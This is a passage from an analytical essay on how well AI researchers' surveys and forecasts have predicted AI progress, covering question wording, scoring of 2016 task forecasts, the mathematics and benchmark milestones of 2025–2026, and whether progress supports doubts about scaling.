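Few panelists are likely to have done this calculation during a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others answered the question as written, so it is unclear exactly what the 23% measures.

Within weeks, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the format, saying that researchers can check a forecast of the panel's opinion in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. He also said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. Titotal accepted that the problem affected only one question out of 18, but thought that question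 was one of the most important. He suggested asking people for their own probabilities as well as their forecasts of the panel.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. With no lower option, panelists might take this as the minimum and adjust their expectations upward. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. On research, at least, the scenario was too cautious. It described AI as rarely finding novel solutions to difficult problems, which the mathematical results of 2026 have already contradicted. But to find out whether the options influenced the answers, LEAP would have to give some panelists a different set of scenarios.

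The Forecasting Research Institute used a better format for the AGI question in LEAP's eighth wave. Panelists forecast a single event, a majority agreeing that AGI existed, instead of a share of votes, though they still had to consider whether the panel might be wrong.

### What does "unlikely" mean?

In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to a question that gave no date, didn't ask for a probability and didn't define "current approaches". AAAI doesn't report testing another wording, so we don't know how much a different one would have changed the result.

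The same person could defend almost any answer. Here are the beliefs of one invented researcher, with the labels ESPAI attaches to probabilities:

| What the researcher takes the question to mean | By 2040 | Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of existing models (strict reading) | 8%, "very unlikely" | 30%, "unlikely" |
| Deep learning as a whole (broad reading) | 50%, "even odds" | 75%, "likely" |

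All four beliefs are compatible, because a later deadline or a broader reading can only raise the chance.

ESPAI uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10% and "unlikely" for 10–40%. With these ranges, a rough average is possible for the AAAI respondents. Assume that "very unlikely" means 5%, "unlikely" means 25%, and the other 24% of respondents gave scaling a 65% chance on average. AAAI's headline figure doesn't separate "unlikely" from "very unlikely", so there are two extreme cases:

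- If all 76% chose "very unlikely": 0.76 × 5% + 0.24 × 65% ≈ 19%
- If all 76% chose "unlikely": 0.76 × 25% + 0.24 × 65% ≈ 35%

The average chance that scaling works is therefore between about 19% and 35%, or 27% if the two answers were equally common. If "unlikely" meant 40% to everyone who chose it, the upper figure would rise to 46%, and if "very unlikely" meant zero, the lower one would fall to about 16%. So a large majority of researchers could be sceptical of scaling without confidently dismissing it, since a typical researcher might still give it a one-in-four chance of working.

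An ESPAI question on a different subject shows how this can happen. Respondents rated how likely it was that AI in 2028 would be able to explain its decisions truthfully and in a way users could understand. Although 61% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", the average probability was about 36% when each answer was counted as the midpoint of its range.

ESPAI printed the numbers beside the words, and experiments suggest that this helps. Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021) tested how well 1,202 people's interpretations of probabilities matched an official scheme that assigns a range to each phrase. Their interpretations matched the scheme better when they saw numbers, or words and numbers together, than when they saw words alone. They were also better at telling low probabilities from high ones. The participants were reading forecasts,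 but survey respondents have a similar problem when they must decide whether the probability they have in mind counts as "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

Describing a probability in words can also imply advice. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers did the opposite. "Scaling is unlikely to work" sounds like a reason not to try, whereas "scaling has a 30% chance of working" might sound like a reason to invest, given how much AGI could be worth.

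Wording matters for questions about scaling because many researchers also have opinions about whether the field should pursue it. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 72% thought the field focused too much on scale. Someone with that view who gave scaling a 40% chance might well tick "unlikely", partly as a comment on priorities. Asking for a number would make it harder to express such attitudes by accident, though it wouldn't remove them.

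### What would a better question look like?

Adding a date and a percentage to the AAAI question would help, but one problem would remain. Scaling might be enough to reach AGI, but researchers could find a faster method first. A question about what will happen could therefore understate respondents' confidence in scaling. Surveys should ask separately whether scaling would be enough and whether it will get there first.

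The question about whether scaling would be enough has to be hypothetical, so nobody can check the answers against what happens. It should assume plenty of computing power, to separate doubts about the methods from doubts about money, chips and electricity. Asking the same question about deep learning as a whole would distinguish the strict reading (larger models alone) from the broad one (any form of deep learning). It would also catch mistakes, since anyone who gives the broad reading a lower chance than the strict one has misread something.

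The forecast needs a deadline and someone to judge it. The definition of AGI below follows LEAP's eighth wave, and the last question follows titotal's suggestion to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the judges. To measure the effect of the wording, organisers could also give half of the respondents a version of question 3 that asks for the years in which each outcome involving AGI will reach a 10% and a 50% chance, with "never" as an allowed answer.

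A survey could ask researchers four separate questions about scaling and AGI. It would define AGI as an AI system that anyone can buy, that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Existing methods would be ways of designing, training and running AI systems that researchers had described publicly by December 31, 2026, including pretraining, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and agent software. Scaling would mean using these methods with more computing power, more data or larger models. Faster chips and routine adjustments would count as scaling, but a new kind of network or a new way of training would not. The first question would ask for the probability that developers could build AGI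 by December 31, 2040 if nobody developed new methods after 2026, but developers could use 10,000 times as much computing power as the largest training run before that cutoff and all the data they could collect or generate. The second would keep the same resources and deadline but also allow new methods, as long as the system still consisted mainly of trained neural networks. The third would ask what will really happen by the same deadline, without assuming any particular amount of computing power. Researchers would divide 100% among four outcomes: developers built the first AGI by scaling existing methods, the first AGI consists mainly of neural networks but depends on at least one new method, the first AGI consists mainly of something other than neural networks, or AGI does not exist. The fourth would ask for the probability that the first of these outcomes will receive the most votes when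 50 AI researchers, chosen at random from the authors at leading AI conferences, vote in January 2041 on which one occurred.

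## How accurate have AI researchers' earlier forecasts been?

Some of the forecasts in these surveys can now be checked. Respondents to the 2016 ESPAI were about right on the overall pace of progress across a list of narrow tasks, but they underestimated progress in language and code and overestimated it in games. Forecasts from the past few years have mostly underestimated progress, by the widest margin in mathematics.

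### The early predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists these and many others. It includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often AI researchers are wrong.

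Polls are better evidence than individual predictions because they include people who would never have volunteered a bold one. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists on when computers would show adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom reproduce the results as 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. If so, 37 of 62 (60%) chose a date no later than about 2022 and were too early. The largest group chose more than fifty years and has been right so far.

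Forecasts were much more pessimistic at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 people who voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said it would take more than fifty years and another 41% said it would never happen. Only 7% expected it within 25 years.

Müller and Bostrom also cite a 2014 review in which Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh say that AI predictions are often inaccurate and tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. Some later surveys fit this pattern suspiciously well. Müller and Bostrom's own respondents put human-level AI about 27 years away, and ESPAI's 2023 respondents put it 24 years away. But the 2006 voters don't fit the pattern, and neither do ESPAI's 2016 respondents, who gave a date 45 years away.

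None of the modern surveys' 50% dates has arrived yet, but a few of the 10% dates have. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 ESPAI, reports that respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, or by 2025. HLMI didn't arrive by then, but events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this is hardly any evidence about the respondents' accuracy.

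### How did the 2016 task forecasts turn out?

Respondents to the 2016 survey also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, from transcribing speech to assembling LEGO, and many of the dates they gave were early. Levermore (2023), in a blog post for the research group Rethink Priorities, checked which tasks were feasible by February 2023. Levermore took the median years by which respondents gave AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each task, and sorted the tasks by the implied chance that they would be feasible by then.

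| Chance respondents gave the task by the time of scoring | Tasks | Feasible by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| Over 90% | 1 | 1 |

Respondents' answers implied that about 9 tasks would be feasible, and Levermore counted 10.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if every date they gave had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer, so their general sense of how fast AI would progress was good.

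They were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks, and a forecaster who gave every task the same 31% chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts. That comparison is unfair to the experts, because nobody knew in 2016 that the right number was 31%. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks and got a worse score of 0.31, but that was a single shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, which is still worse than the experts' score, so the respondents knew something about the order, but not much.

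The table splits the tasks by type to show where the forecasts went wrong. It counts a task as early if it was feasible before its 50% date, and as late if it was still not feasible by then. The feasibility judgements are Levermore's, as is the allowance of one year for a lab to do the work.

| Result by February 2023 | Playing games | Robotics | All other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 0 | 6 |
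| Date passed, task feasible | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Late | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Date not reached, task not yet feasible | 3 | 2 | 13 |

The early tasks included writing Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The late ones were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes, and folding laundry. Outside games, no software task was late. The survey included only three robotics tasks, and only one of them was due, so it can't show much about the accuracy of robotics forecasts.

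By mid-2026 the 50% dates had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks, so somebody could now do a much better version of this exercise. Two of the other four tasks are mathematical. One was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate contest, which respondents put 35 years away. AI systems that solve famous open problems can presumably solve contest problems with known solutions, so AI reached this level about 25 years early. Respondents to the same survey expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by the end of 2021, three decades before they expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants.

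### Why is it hard to score "feasible"?

ESPAI asked when these tasks would become feasible, not when somebody would do them. It counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would make that choice.

It is hard to judge whether a task is feasible when the leading AI companies aren't working on it. In 2019 AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached the top league of the game StarCraft, above 99.8% of ranked players. The survey's standard was to beat the best human players at least half of the time, and Levermore marked the task as not feasible. But DeepMind had moved on to other projects. Another year of work might have been enough, which is what the survey question asks, but nobody can check. Angry Birds presents the same problem, because the richest AI companies have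 little reason to master it.

A task is feasible if a lab has done it, but a task that no lab has done might be feasible too, and labs may keep some results private. The scoring errors are therefore mostly feasible tasks counted as infeasible, and Levermore thinks the true count is probably higher than 10, with a range of 7 to 15. If it were 15, the respondents' forecasts would look clearly too slow.

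ESPAI's forecasts about jobs are even harder to check. In its questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" when forecasting the automation of occupations. A shop could keep employing salespeople for decades after machines could replace them, so employment figures can't show whether a forecast was right.

How accurate a survey's forecasts look can also depend on which form of the question is scored. Levermore scored only the answers in which people named years for fixed probabilities, which tend to give earlier dates. Respondents asked in that form gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years. Those asked for the probability within ten years gave 27.5%.

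### The mathematics forecast

In the December 2024 ESPAI, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem was about 2054. Todd, who highlights this figure, says the question was about an unsolved problem "like a Millennium problem". According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2023 question was about solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem", and the forecast was 27 years, or 2050. ESPAI uses nearly the same questions each time, so the 2024 wording was probably very similar.

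The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

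Respondents expected a wait of about thirty years, and it took less than two.

The question's wording probably doesn't explain the forecast's error. Respondents may have imagined an AI working alone, whereas Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the famous proof, at least at first. But Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If the question meant several problems and not just one, AI has met that standard too.

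The forecast was a median, so it didn't rule out an early success. Suppose a respondent thought the chance of success was the same every year and reached 50% after thirty years. The chance within the first two years would then be:

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%

A respondent who expected progress to start slowly would have given an even lower probability. Events with a 4.5% chance happen about once in 22 times, so this miss alone doesn't prove that the respondents were unreasonable. It is more serious alongside the Putnam forecast and the others below, which were all wrong in the same direction. However, these mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated AI's mathematical ability would get all of them wrong.

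The LEAP panel did somewhat better on an easier question. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The same experts gave 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. A straight line between the 2030 and 2040 forecasts crosses 50% in about 2037, which is 17 years earlier than the ESPAI median but still more than a decade late. The experts disagreed a lot. The top quarter put the chance by 2040 at about 81% and the bottom quarter at 30%, according to a summary of the survey by Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

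Todd, a member of that panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls this forecast "woefully off". Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many ESPAI respondents may have expected the same. They may also have reasoned that if the world's mathematicians had solved only one of these problems in 24 years, even an AI as good as the best of them might need decades.

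The researchers seem to have missed how well reinforcement learning suits mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers. Checking whether a shirt is folded well is harder to automate.

Some people considered this milestone important before AI reached it, and not everyone thought it would be easy. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier even the most sceptical computer scientists would have named AI solving the Clay problems as a reason to panic. He complains about people who now say that nobody ever doubted it. Some people doubted it until recently. Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

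### Did superforecasters or the public do better?

Superforecasters have predicted AI progress less accurately than experts on several tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked both groups, among other questions, how AI would perform on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading by 2025. When the institute scored the forecasts in 2025, it found that experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and superforecasters 2.3%. Google DeepMind's Gemini reached that standard in July 2025.

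The groups have been closer together on LEAP. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the best AI can complete 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
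| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two. Rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year would have meant doubling about every seven months, which is fast by most standards. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year, and in October that still looked about right.

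In their longer-range forecast, the panel's experts expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by about 2030. If the horizon does reach 6 hours by the end of 2026 and then doubles every seven months, it will pass 8 hours in spring 2027.

LEAP members also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual top score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

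In a comparison published in October 2026, Todd concludes that nearly everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. Todd has a stake in this conclusion. The comparison defends Todd's March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and which critics accused of repeating company hype. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare. But several of the errors Todd reports are Todd's own, and the Forecasting Research Institute's figures on time horizons also support the conclusion.

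Todd suggests that part of the problem was arithmetic. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. In terms of odds, a score of 2% is 1 to 49, and the 40.7% on FrontierMath a year later is about 0.69 to 1, roughly 34 times higher. Another 34-fold increase would give odds of 23 to 1, or a score of 96% by the end of 2026, very close to what happened. But the forecast depends heavily on the starting score. Starting instead from the 24% that OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024 gives a forecast of only 60%.

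### A group that got the benchmarks nearly right

A different group predicted that first year's FrontierMath results almost exactly. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. A review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
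|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
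| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The organisers recruited respondents mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, so the group was far from a random sample of AI researchers. Most had little experience in the field, half expected HLMI by 2030, and all had chosen to take a survey about fast AI progress. They forecast benchmark scores well, though those who answered late had an advantage because o3 was announced halfway through the survey and they could see that scores had jumped. Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half.

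According to Epoch AI, the revenue forecasts were too low partly because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before. It grew almost fivefold. The starting figure in the survey was also out of date, but correcting it would have closed only part of the gap.

The group's record on forecasting dangers was mixed. It gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. Many forecasters had thought that models would struggle to invent new threats. They also didn't expect models to reach the threshold the other way, by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, but they were wrong.

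### Who was too fast?

AI forecasters haven't always underestimated progress. Coefficient Giving (2023) reports that a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Metaculus's own review, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, found that its AI forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. Anyone who concluded from that period that forecasters tend to overestimate AI progress would have been poorly prepared for 2025.

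More recently, company leaders have predicted progress too early, though perhaps not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that anything they promised within six months took between six and 18 months. Their record looks worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as wrong. The wrong predictions include one by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and one by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

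The Ledger also lists as wrong a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. In October 2026, Infobae reported that Claude was writing over 90% of the code at Anthropic by September. The prediction was therefore less than two years late, at least at one company. Calling it wrong is accurate but not very informative, because a forecast of 2035 would also have been wrong, and by much more. Five famous predictions are also a poor sample, since people remember the most extreme ones.

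The leaders' main prediction is still open. Wladawsky-Berger summarises it as human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, far earlier than the LEAP panel expects.

The clearest case of an eminent researcher predicting change too early is Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists' jobs. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would overtake them within five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), published in a conservative news outlet, reports that Hinton has since admitted the mistake. AI has made radiologists more productive without replacing them. Reading scans is only part of their job, and a hospital also has to trust the system, pay for it and decide who is responsible for its errors.

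Most forecasters were right to expect this sort of delay in the wider economy. Todd, like most of the LEAP panel, had predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and wrote in October 2026 that there had been none. Use at work has grown a little faster than forecast. AI assisted in 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most panelists had expected about 4%. Revenue has grown much faster than forecast. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had reached $100 billion by July.

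*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes a very rapid path to superhuman AI, was too fast in some ways and too slow in others. Todd cites its creators' estimate that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in the scenario. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Do these errors carry over to AGI forecasts?

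If researchers underestimate how quickly AI will improve on benchmarks, that is some evidence that their dates for AGI are also too late, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. So forecasting benchmarks accurately for one year doesn't show who is right about HLMI. Because 90% of the sample expected HLMI by 2040, we also can't infer from this comparison how someone who expects it in 2100 would have done.

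People can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree partly about how much a benchmark score means. Someone who thinks tests leave out most of what makes work difficult can reasonably keep the same date for AGI after seeing AI reach 94% on FrontierMath.

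The date for HLMI depends on the slowest task, because machines must be able to do them all, so an error in the forecast for any other task makes no difference. Suppose a researcher in 2024 expected AI to do office work by 2040, do skilled manual work by 2050 and solve famous mathematical problems by 2054. This researcher's date for HLMI was 2054. When AI solved the mathematical problems in 2026, the date moved only to 2050, when the researcher expected AI to do skilled manual work. Under a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work, the date moved from 2054 to 2040. A researcher who had always expected manual work to come last, in 2070 for example, had no reason to change the HLMI date.

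The researcher's three forecasts shouldn't be treated as separate, because they were probably based on the same beliefs about the speed of progress. Todd's early forecasts predicted progress that was too slow, largely because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often assumed a pace between that trend and the older, slower one. Anyone who made the same assumption about AGI should now move that date earlier too. AI that can do original mathematics may also help researchers improve AI, which would bring the other tasks closer.

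The 2016 ESPAI gives a reason not to infer too much from accurate short-run forecasts. Its respondents predicted the average pace of progress on narrow tasks well over the next six years. But they put HLMI in 2061, and researchers surveyed in 2023 put it in 2047, so at least one of those dates is off by at least seven years. Levermore looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades, and found none either way.

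## Has progress since the 2025 survey borne out the doubts about scaling?

AI systems have improved at most of the abilities that AAAI's panel found lacking in early 2025. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, agent software and new training methods, not just from larger models. This supports the doubters if "scaling up current AI approaches" meant enlarging the models of the time, but counts against them if it meant continuing with deep learning as a whole. Whether either approach can reach AGI is still unsettled, because no system clearly meets the more demanding definitions of it.

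### What did the AAAI panel think was missing?

The Decoder lists the main gaps that the panel described: long-term planning, continual learning, a structured episodic memory, causal reasoning, and interaction with the physical world. The list came from the panel, not the 475 people who answered the survey, so it gives possible reasons for doubting scaling but doesn't show which ones the 76% had. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), which drew on discussions with AAAI Fellows and other researchers in February and March 2025, raises some of the same concerns, citing studies that found language models weak at planning and causal reasoning.

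AI has become much better at long-term planning, which means pursuing a goal through many steps that depend on one another. On the computer-use test OSWorld, AI agents' scores rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, close to the human score of 72.35%, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has also grown faster than most forecasters expected. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, describes an agent called AIDE² that ran unsupervised for eight days and found seven successive improvements to its own software. In all these cases, though, people set the goal and a computer could score the result. AI does much worse when it has to choose a promising line of research for itself, as a test by Epoch AI showed in October 2026.

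Continual learning is harder to judge. People learn from each day's work, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its training ends. Longer reasoning doesn't change them, so the next user gets the same model. Some agents get around this by storing what they learn outside the model. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a second overview, reports that ELITE, a system that revises its own agent software, raised a score on the programming test SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model.

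Self-Rewriting goes further by having a model edit its own parameters. It improved a 27-billion-parameter model by 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems the model had not seen, with gains in eight consecutive rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse, and nobody has shown that the method works for training in general. These systems accumulate improvements, but they are still far from learning a job over several years as an employee would.

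Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as what a client said at last Tuesday's meeting. According to AAAI's chapter on factual accuracy, language models rebuild memories from scattered pieces of information instead of retrieving them from a fixed store. Agents can now write notes and read them later, and Huxiu gives the example of Reflexion, which keeps a record of its mistakes. Notes can partly substitute for episodic memory, but the agent has to select what to record and find it again when needed. The coding and puzzle benchmarks don't test this ability separately, so their scores provide little evidence about whether this gap has closed.

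The panel's concern about causal reasoning was partly about how AI learns. According to AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, a system that only watches the world usually learns which things occur together, while one that acts can test what causes what. The chapter adds that a body is one way to do this, but not strictly the only one. Recent models can learn how an unfamiliar game works by trying actions and watching the effects, a simple form of causal learning. But a game has few variables and lets the player experiment freely, while a doctor who wants to know whether a drug caused a patient's recovery has neither advantage.

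The evidence of progress is weakest for the physical world. Huxiu reports that an AI system called JARVIS completed a cycle of work on a filter for 60-hertz signals by itself, and that the first version weakened the signal by 50.6 decibels, about 340-fold in amplitude. This was a physical result, but far narrower than what an electrician does in a day. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) names "physical AI" as one of the year's main themes, but Benaich is an investor, and interest in robots isn't evidence that they work well.

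However, in its chapter on robots, the AAAI panel saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance and suggested that researchers might already have most of the building blocks. Someone with that view could have expected robots to arrive late without thinking that they needed a different kind of AI.

### What happened on ARC-AGI?

The ARC-AGI tests are a useful case because their designers try to measure how well a system learns something new, not how much it already knows. François Chollet, an AI researcher and longstanding critic of relying on scale, created the first version in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

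ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things, so the test measures exploration and planning as well as pattern-finding. Players score higher if they need fewer actions.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
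| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The earlier scores come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also reports that people could solve all the new games. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

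A sceptic can point out that in March 2026 the best systems scored almost nothing on the games in ARC-AGI-3, though they had already passed 80% on ARC-AGI-2. If they had acquired a general ability to learn new rules, it should have helped them at least a little in the games. Their low scores suggest that each improvement was narrower than it looked, and that developers had to work on the new kind of problem before models could solve it.

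But the best score on the standard set-up rose from under 1% to 79% in only eight months. Even if developers have to deal with each weakness separately, they could still reach AGI if there aren't too many weaknesses and each takes months rather than decades. The next test in the series will help to show which view is right. If new models do well on it from the first day, they have probably learned something general, but if they start near zero again, the sceptic's explanation will look more plausible.

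### Did larger models produce the gains?

Companies rarely publish enough about how they train their best models for outsiders to tell exactly how much progress came from size and how much from other changes. But a few comparisons from around the time of the AAAI survey separate the two.

Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. An early version of o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, then scored 75.7%. It scored 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power on the problems. Chollet concluded that a larger GPT-4 could not have achieved these scores and that further progress would need new ideas.

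Results in mathematics are similar, but more favorable to larger models. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, and compared it with others on a 2024 school mathematics contest. GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, up from GPT-4o's 9.3%, but o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 87.3%.

These results fit the 2020 scaling law, under which ten times as much pretraining compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. A reduction like that can bring useful new abilities, but it would be surprising if that alone raised a model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to 95.8%.

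The software around a model also affects its scores. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by almost 30 percentage points because of the set-up, and ELITE reduced failures on SWE-bench Pro from 40.0% to 14.4% with the same underlying model. A larger training run can't explain either difference.

It doesn't follow that size was unimportant, because agent software may work only with a capable model. Here are some invented scores for a small and a large model:

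| | Without agent software | With agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5% | 10% |
| Large model | 20% | 70% |

If developers enlarge the model first, size adds 15 points and the software adds 50. If they start with the software, the software adds 5 points and size adds 60. Both are accurate, so we can't credit scaling with a single percentage of the improvement. Self-Rewriting may be a real example, since it helped a model with 27 billion parameters but not smaller ones.

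### Can the doubters be right on one reading and wrong on the other?

Whether these gains count as scaling depends on what a respondent would have called a current approach in early 2025.

| Source of improvement | Available by early 2025? | Larger versions of existing models (strict reading) | Deep learning as a whole (broad reading) |
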